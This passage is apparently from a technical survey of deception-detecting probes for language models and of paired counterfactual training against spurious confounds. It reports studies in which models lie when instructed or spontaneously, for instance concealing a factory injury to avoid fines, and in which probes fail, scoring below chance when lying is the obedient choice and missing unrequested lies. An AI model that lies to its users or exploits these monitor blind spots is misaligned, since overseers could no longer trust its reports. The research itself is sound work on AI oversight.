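Natarajan and colleagues measured how the choice of instruction pair affects a probe. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs. Sixteen target particular types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery, and seven are controls for behaviour such as joking. The other 34 reword the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens.

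The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the options in the experiment, which included dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers on Gemma.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive and ignore the content of the statement. The result shows that content matters little, but the design nearly guarantees this because both examples in a pair contain the same statement. The result also doesn't separate intent from the other effects of an instruction.

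The researchers next tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses:

| Instruction pair | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' pair | 0.689 |
| One pair, chosen on a small separate sample | 0.721 |
| The best deception-type pair for each dataset, chosen on the test results | 0.797 |

Probes trained on part of a dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases, so the activations contained the information, but the instruction pairs had produced different directions.

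The bottom row suggests training a separate probe for each type of deception. However, choosing the probe with the best test score inflates the result even when the probes differ only by chance. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe was again the best of the 16 in 45% of trials, compared with 6% for guessing, so some of the differences are real. But a developer would need labeled lies from the intended setting to choose a probe this way.

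They also tried to choose the probe in advance, from the type of deception alone. They generated 16 new datasets, each by telling the model to deceive, or not to deceive, in one particular way. The matching probe beat the original pair's probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked among the top three of 16 probes on eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, though unevenly, and this test again used lies that the model told on instruction.

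### Role-play and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on 1,486 factual questions. Three models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter's world. Every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's, so a probe could classify every answer correctly by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they placed both answers after the character's prompt.

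A third test separated whether an answer is true from whether it follows instructions. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the test compared the probe's scores for a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank the false answer as more truthful.

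| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, Zou and colleagues | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play scenarios with honest and deceptive answers | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructed answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
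| True and false answers after the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements of fact in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements plus questions with conflicting instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The bottom row is the researchers' own probe. Among the others, the scores in the fifth and sixth rows changed least when both answers followed the same prompt. Those two probes were trained on examples that differ in the answer but never in the instruction. However, the probe trained on statements of fact fell to 0.215 on Gemma 4 31B. The probes differ in more than their training data. The top two have nearly the same data but different fitting methods and layers, and their scores in the second column are far apart.

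Inserting an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it might also make a probe fail. To check, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991, so insertion alone doesn't explain its failure.

Unlike the other probes, this one asks the model whether its last message was a lie and uses the activations at the yes-or-no reply. The wording of the question matters little, and *Did you lie?* (2026) reports median balanced accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79 for three versions. The probe's training data still contrast an honest instruction with a deceptive one, whichever wording is used.

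The bracket test suggests why probes trained on instruction pairs can score below chance. A true statement obeys the honest instruction and violates the dishonest one, so disobedience correlates with the "dishonest" label. Leaving out the final tokens weakens this correlation but may not remove it. When a model's role requires it to lie, lying is obedient, so a probe that relied on obedience would rank lies as more honest than truthful answers.

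In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked about known software faults in the 737 MAX. The probe trained on the original instruction pair flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it correctly. On the dataset containing such cases, the original probe had an AUC of 0.374, and the best targeted probe had an AUC of 0.697.

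Pairing can't be the only source of this confound. In the "Did you lie?" training data, honest and deceptive answers both follow their instructions, yet the probe scored 0.141 on the bracket test. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest links dishonesty with rule-breaking inside the model. If so, a probe could learn the link even from data where obedience doesn't predict the label. The link seems stronger in some models than in others, since the same kind of probe scored 0.990 on Gemma 4.

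### Lies that nobody requested

A monitor would mostly need to catch lies that a model tells on its own initiative. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed setting, the system prompt states a fact and tells the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to leave out relevant information. In the spontaneous setting, the system prompt gives the model a fact and a motive to deceive. For example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a faulty guard led to an injury, and reporting the fault would bring heavy fines.

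Luikham trained two-way probes to separate honest from deceptive responses and three-way probes to distinguish honesty, fabrication and omission. The first column of percentages shows the two-way probes' balanced accuracy, and the other columns show the three-way probes' accuracy on each class.

| Trained on → tested on | Honest or deceptive | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
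| Instructed → instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 98.0% | 100% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 93.4% | 92.5% | 77.1% | 94.5% |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 89.3% | 16.4% | 39.3% | 99.5% |

Luikham describes the three-way probes in the bottom row as no better than chance. This is true for the two types of deception, where guessing would give 33%, but the probes recognized nearly all honest responses.

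The 89.3% for the two-way probe calls for more caution because Luikham obtained it with the combination that transferred best: training at the last token of the prompt, applying the probe to the response, and using layer 35. In one run, the same kind of probe scored 50.0% at layers 20 and 25 and 87.3% at layer 35. Probes trained on instructed responses scored 100% on other instructed responses at all five layers tested, so accuracy in the instructed setting can't be used to choose a layer.

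In the instructed data, the instruction determined the label, so a probe could separate the classes by detecting the instruction. Spontaneous examples lack this cue, so a probe trained on them has to use something else, which evidently exists in instructed lies too. Luikham offers two other explanations for the uneven transfer: spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, which force a probe to learn a more general feature, or its noisier labels may discourage reliance on details of one setting. GPT-4.1 Mini supplied those labels and, in a check of 120 responses, agreed with a human about 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission.

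*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) provides further evidence of this difference between settings, using other detectors. The detectors' AUCs for separating lies from truthful responses were between 0.90 and 1.00 when a prompt had asked for the lie, and between 0.53 and 0.72 when it had not. Unrequested lies made up only 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model, so an average over all the lies would have hidden most of the detectors' failure on unrequested ones.

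### Pairs for stakes and flattery

Bajwa and Poesio applied paired training to three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, they used Goldowsky-Dill's design with 306 true facts. For high stakes, they paired messages about serious situations with messages about trivial ones. For sycophancy, a professor states a false belief, and the model either agrees with it or corrects it. They compared five probes per behaviour, and the table shows the best result in each test.

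| Behaviour | What differs within a pair | AUC, same kind of data | AUC, other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The instruction | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar), 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High stakes | The situation and nearly all the wording | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | The reply | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

A probe's score on the two deception tests can depend greatly on how each test is built. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the answers in a pair are identical and only the scenario in the system prompt makes one deceptive. In Roleplaying, the scenario is the same and the answers differ. A probe that detected only deceptive contexts could therefore do well on AI Liar but would fail on Roleplaying. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model, and Bajwa and Poesio think the difference in model size is a plausible reason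 for their lower score.

The high-stakes pairs are loosely matched. One pair contrasts a request to help design a park with a request to assess whether a dam will fail, which leaves many differences in vocabulary that a probe could use. All five probes scored between 0.20 and 0.28 lower on real conversations, although these conversations also differ from the training messages in length and format.

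In the sycophancy data, a probe could learn to detect agreement with the user. Bajwa and Poesio tried to prevent this by including cases where the professor is right and agreement is honest, which make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples. This weakens the shortcut, but a probe that detected only agreement would still have an AUC of about 0.855 (0.71 + 0.29/2). The best result on the same kind of data, 0.976, is well above this. If the arithmetic test contains a similar share of honest agreement, the 0.879 on that test is only slightly above it. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not directly compare sycophantic agreement with honest agreement.

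### Training on conflicts between truth and instruction

The probe in the bottom row of von Klinski's table was also trained on a second kind of pair, which separates truth from obedience. In the ordinary examples, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a true statement also obeys the user. The researchers added questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" with a system prompt that tells the model always to answer "No". They inserted both answers and labeled "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the system prompt.

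These questions would create the opposite confound if used alone, because the false answer is always the obedient one. Combined with the ordinary statements, they stop obedience from reliably predicting the label, much as original and edited reviews balance each other. They do the same for likelihood, another confound the researchers identified. True answers are usually more probable, but under these instructions the false answer received over 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

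Von Klinski and colleagues trained a version of the probe on only the earlier probe's two topics, to separate the effect of the new questions from that of new subject matter. On role-play, when both answers followed the character's prompt, its AUC was 0.975, compared with 0.885 without the conflicting questions. On the bracket test, the AUC rose from 0.105 to 1.000. The role-play gain is better evidence of general improvement, because the bracket test measures the same confound that the new data target.

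The improvement has limits. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe scored 0.900 when both answers came after the character's prompt, below the 0.934 of the probe trained on true and false answers after the same context. It scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. Other confounds also remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three of the researchers' tests for specific confounds but 0.171 when both answers came after the character's prompt.

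Jayabahu used a similar remedy. It trained the probe on conversations with both allies and rivals and labeled each with the true value. The AUC on rivals rose from 0.006 to 1.000. This training set was about twice as large and included labeled examples of the situation in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have found a stored copy of it, which a monitor would rarely have available.

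Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the training data the same but restricted the directions available to the probe. They split Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the Roleplaying answers into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model read the examples at the two ends of each component and rated how well the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. For instance, a contrast between concealment and openness might apply widely, while a contrast between two story settings would not. The researchers then trained a probe on only the 19 highest-rated components.

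The AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports of insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. The method used no examples from either test. A search that used labeled test examples reached 0.929 and 0.832, so the ratings recovered 78% of the search's gain on insider trading and 25% on underperformance. Fomin lost accuracy by deleting the directions that identified a prompt's source. Yoo and Skapars instead selected directions by their apparent meaning, which may have kept more of the useful information. They tested this on only one model and one training set.

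## When paired training fails

The instruction pairs used to train lie-detecting probes caused problems because the instruction changed obedience as well as honesty. Pairs can also cause problems by differing too little, when an editor changes only one of the features that determine the label.

### Edits that cover only one cause

Suppose a policy treats an image as unsafe if it shows either a weapon or a threatening gesture, such as a finger drawn across the throat. A team has 1,000 unsafe images that all show a weapon, and 400 of them also show the gesture. Editors remove every weapon, change nothing else, and label the results safe. The gesture now appears in 400 unsafe images and 400 safe ones, so it doesn't help predict the label, and a classifier learns to ignore it. The classifier would then label an image of the gesture without a weapon as safe.

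Under the team's own policy, 400 of the "safe" labels are wrong because the images still show the gesture. A reviewer who checked only that the weapon was gone, rather than applying the whole policy, would miss the error. The team can fix this by labeling an image safe only when both the weapon and the gesture are gone, and by adding pairs that differ only in the gesture.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this failure with a model in which each feature is a number. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features follow normal distributions:

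**x**ᵣ ~ N(*y***μ**ᵣ, σᵣ²I)  **x**ₛ ~ N(*y***μ**ₛ, σₛ²I)

The robust features **x**ᵣ relate to the label in the same way in every source, as weapons and gestures do under the policy. The spurious features **x**ₛ are confounds whose relation to the label can change between sources. Least-squares regression on unedited data gives weight to both because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

An ideal editor leaves **x**ₛ unchanged and shifts the robust features by −2*y***μ**ᵣ, the vector from the centre of the example's own class to the centre of the other. Regression on originals and edits together then gives **x**ₛ a weight of zero. But if the editor shifts only some of the robust features, the rest are indistinguishable from confounds and also get a weight of zero.

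The cost depends on how much of the evidence the editor covers. Let both σ's equal 1, let **μ**ᵣ and **μ**ₛ each have length 1, and let *m* be the part of **μ**ᵣ's squared length that belongs to the edited features. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the predictions of the fully edited model, on data where the confounds carry no information. Their definitions lead to

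error without edits = 1/6

error with incomplete edits = (1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*))

The error is 0.30 with *m* = 0.25, almost twice the error without any edits, but falls to 0.06 with *m* = 0.8. The errors with and without edits are equal at *m* = 0.5. Joshi and He's proposition gives a higher break-even point, about 0.77, which these formulas don't reproduce. On either figure, editing a small part of the evidence is worse than editing none.

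They looked for the same effect in the edited natural language inference examples from Kaushik and colleagues. They used simple rules to sort the edits into six types, then trained RoBERTa either on 700 original examples and their 700 edited partners, all with one type of edit, or on 1,400 unedited examples. The table shows accuracy on test edits of each type.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
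|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited items | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it on negations by 14.3. Training on word replacements improved accuracy only on word replacements and lowered it on every other type. Training on phrase replacements transferred better to other types, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost anything, but it did not improve accuracy on phrase replacements.

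The harm was smaller on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, where only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit in the test, by 1.7 to 11.8 points, while training on negation edits lowered it by two or three points on two types.

More varied edits recover much of the loss. Joshi and He started with insertions alone and added the other types one at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 items. Accuracy on MNLI, the inference dataset with other kinds of text, rose as they added types, and training on the full mixture gave higher accuracy than training on 1,400 unedited items. Part of that rise may come from swapping insertions, which transferred badly, for phrase replacements, which transferred well.

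Edited examples had an advantage only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, unedited ones did better, which fits the equal-size comparison by Huang and colleagues. With all the edits, BERT still gained half a point on MNLI, but the better-pretrained RoBERTa lost 3.8 points. Collecting more edits evidently doesn't make them more varied if workers keep using the same few tricks. Joshi and He suggest having a language model rewrite different parts of each text and asking people only for the labels.

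### Traces and habits of the editors

If editors rely on an easy trick, it can also become a new confound. Huang and colleagues suspected that editors of the inference items had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, and Joshi and He confirmed this by counting the labels. On MNLI items where the hypothesis contains a negation but isn't a contradiction, training on the edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. The edits also strengthened a second known confound, which is that sentences sharing most of their words tend to agree in meaning.

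A team can look for such traces before it trains its main classifier. The simplest check is to train a separate classifier to tell edited examples from originals, as Kaushik and colleagues did with film reviews. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) describes a version in which people try to pick out the edited images. A score of 50% means that they are guessing, and 100% means that every edit is visible. For images, the trained classifier is the stricter test, because a network can use faint marks that people can't see.

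A high score matters much less when both classes have edited partners, so two-sided editing is the main remedy. The more telling check is whether anything the editor added predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues provide a test for single words. If a word appears in *n* examples of a balanced dataset, and a share *p* of them are safe, then

*z* = (*p* − ½) / √(1/(4*n*))

Suppose "legally" appears in 120 prompts, 90 of them safe. Then *z* is 5.5, which exceeds the threshold of about 5 for a vocabulary of 28,000 words, so the skew is too large to be chance. The test can't distinguish a trace left by the editor from a word that properly goes with the label. But if "legally" is skewed among the edited partners and not among the originals, the editor probably introduced the skew.

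Gardner and colleagues also advise using different editing processes for training and test data. Hiring more editors tends to average out their personal habits, but not the habits they all pick up from the same instructions.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies the advice about separate processes to classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The confound was the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers added copies with the view changed and the diagnosis kept, and compared this with repeating existing images and with ordinary image alterations, keeping the training set the same size. They then used copies from a second, independent generator to measure how much the classifiers depended on the view. Training on the changed views reduced that dependence without making the classifiers worse at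 detecting effusion. Neither the amount of data nor familiarity with the first generator's marks can explain the result.

### Partners with the wrong label

Most projects check their edits, but many errors still get through when the editor is poor. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of successful edits and 20% of failed ones. If 70% of the edits succeed, about 8% of the accepted partners have the wrong label. If only 30% succeed, 33% do. Label-preserving pairs have the opposite problem, where an edit changes the label when it should have kept it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) analyses what happens when such edits pass an imperfect checker.

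*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much paired training depends on the labels. Its method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each training image until the current classifier changes its prediction. A "teacher", either a person or another network, then judges whether the edit changed what should decide the label. The edited image gets the new label if it did and keeps the old one otherwise. The researchers then retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset and can repeat the process.

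On synthetic images of squares, a human teacher and two kinds of automatic teacher all improved the classifier, while a teacher that decided at random lowered its accuracy to chance. The CORE edits of film reviews helped even though many had wrong labels, but they were only a small share of the training data.

An automatic checker can share the classifier's weaknesses. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that SCE, the editing method in CFKD, sometimes painted masks and textures on faces that could change the predictions of several networks at once without changing anything meaningful. A network used as the checker would therefore accept these edits. For this reason, the paper also scores edits by whether training on them makes a classifier more accurate. Its own method scored higher than SCE on this measure for hair colour in photographs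 (35.5 against 23.4) but lower for the synthetic squares (77.0 against 90.6).

Some labels near the boundary are disputed rather than wrong. If three of five annotators call an edited picture safe and two call it unsafe, a majority vote labels it safe and hides the disagreement. The pair then trains the classifier to make a sharp distinction that people don't make. Dropping such pairs avoids this but leaves few training examples near the boundary. A team can also use the annotators' split as a probability label, or add a middle category like the "controversial" verdict in Qwen3Guard.

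### Confounds that change along with the label

A pair balances only the features its members share, so a confound that changes with the label still predicts it. Image-editing programs are prone to creating such pairs because they learn from the same kinds of correlated data as classifiers. In an example from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, an edit meant to change hair colour also changed gender and makeup. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) acknowledges the same risk for medical scans. Its method restricts each change to a small region of the image, but some edits still altered more than the researchers intended.

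Restricting the region works only if someone knows where the relevant feature is. CFKD instead finds confounds by editing images until the classifier's answer changes. Bender and colleagues applied it to microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries, where the class depends on layers of cells but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The first edits that changed the classifier's answer mostly changed the follicle's size. The teacher kept the original labels for those images, so each edited image and its original formed a label-preserving pair, and nobody had to name the confound beforehand. After retraining, the edits that changed the classifier's answer altered the cells instead.

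This finds only the confounds that the current classifier uses. Retraining may lead the classifier to use a different one, which is one reason to repeat the process.

### Whether balance is the right aim

Schwartz and Stanovsky, in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to dataset balancing itself. Their example has four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier can still memorize the four phrases, and it would then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". To balance the phrases, a team would have to add each one again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate amount of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps the useful signal.

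Too much balance is hardly a risk for label-changing pairs, because the two texts in each pair differ in whatever decides the label, and that difference remains predictive. Too little balance is still a risk, since the four texts already form label-changing pairs, such as "very good" and "very bad", and the shortcut remains. Only more varied examples would rule it out, as the experiments on types of edit also suggest.

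Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are worth keeping. Readers fill gaps in a text with what is usually true, and a model needs similar defaults when context is missing. Where no default is safe, they would rather have the model abstain or ask a question. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where the default does harm. A toxicity classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity falls under that exception, so their argument does not count against the best-known use of balancing.

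Eisenstein shows that informative words arise even in fairly collected data. Suppose one review in ten uses a negation, whatever the reviewer's opinion. A sentence with a positive adjective is then positive 90% of the time, because most people who write "delicious" don't put "wasn't" in front of it. The adjective would be uninformative only if half of all sentences had a negation, or if negation itself became a clue to the opinion. Real language almost never meets such conditions, and a larger grammar adds more of them.

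A word like "kill" is a useful warning sign for a guard model as long as the model also uses the context, since a nearby word like "process" can make it harmless. Pairs can teach this if they keep the word and change its context in both directions, from harmful to harmless and the reverse. Ordinary traffic in the training set can preserve the word's value as a default signal when the context is unclear.

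Pairs can still be useful as a partial measure. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization. An operator can accept a guard that retains some correlations if they cause few serious mistakes, and pairs can target the mistakes that users report.

### What other remedies require

Several other remedies leave the examples alone and change how training uses them. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) divides the training data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and confound, and minimizes the loss of the worst group:

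minimize over θ: max*ᵍ* (average loss of classifier θ on group *g*)

A weapon filter trained in the ordinary way on 475 unsafe photographs and 25 unsafe drawings can learn little from the drawings. Group DRO gives the drawings more weight for as long as they have the highest average loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared group distributionally robust optimization with ordinary training and with giving rare groups more weight. The table shows each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

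| Task | Confound | Smallest group | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | Background | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Inference (MNLI) | Negation | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the negation confound, which the inference edits had made worse, group DRO gained 11.3 points on the worst group. Group DRO doesn't require an editor, but every training example must be labeled for the confound. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that several later methods reduce this labeling but still require confound labels on the validation data.

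Group DRO also needs strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on hair colour was 41.1% both with and without group DRO, because a network that has memorized every training image has no loss left to reduce in any group. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the choice of groups matters too, since some groupings improved worst-group accuracy and others lowered it below that of ordinary training.

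Reweighting requires examples of every rare combination, and the password-game data contain no harmless examples. In causal inference, this requirement is called positivity. Feder and colleagues define it as every kind of unit having some chance of appearing both with and without the treatment. Fomin's adjustments to training added no examples of missing combinations and did not close the gap between sources.

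An operator can also edit the input without changing the classifier. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) changes the confound in each text before the model classifies it. One version averages the predictions over all values of the confound, and another uses a neutral value, for instance by removing every reference to gender. If the content and the confound are independent given the label, the confound shifts the model's log-odds by an amount that depends only on its value, so giving every text the same value shifts them all equally. The operator must still identify the confound and edit each input at least once.

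| Remedy | What a team must have | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The confound labelled on every training example | Misses confounds outside the chosen groups |
| Reweighting | Some examples of every rare combination | Can't fill an empty group |
| More sources | New collections, ideally with both labels in each | Costly when real attacks are rare |
| Editing at prediction time | A named confound and an editor for every input | Slower, and a bad edit can change the request |
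| Label-changing pairs | An editor that changes what decides the label and little else | Edit traces, wrong labels and narrow edits |

Bender and colleagues tested several remedies on common image data. In four of the five datasets, they set the correlation between class and confound at 0.96 and used 1,000 images. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the four combinations of class and confound. DFR refits only a network's last layer on balanced groups, and RR-ClArC penalizes a network for responding to the confound's direction in its activations.

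| Images | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer cells | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD also worked when the rare combinations were missing altogether, a case where DFR and RR-ClArC can't be applied. Bender and colleagues point out that the rival methods received perfect labels for the confound. But in most of their experiments, CFKD's teacher was a network trained on data without the artificial correlation, and a team with such a network could use it as the classifier. The only test with a human teacher used the synthetic squares and a weaker correlation.

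*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports a similar ranking. Group DRO usually outperformed DFR, but CFKD and RR-ClArC gained substantially more on average. Group DRO was easier to tune and gave fairly stable results across datasets.

How paired training ranks against other methods depends on the editing method. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three other editing methods, the scores on cancer cells were 55.3, 48.4 and 50.8, no better than ordinary training. A team with one of those editors and reliable labels for the confound would have done better with group DRO, which scored 72.6 on the same images.
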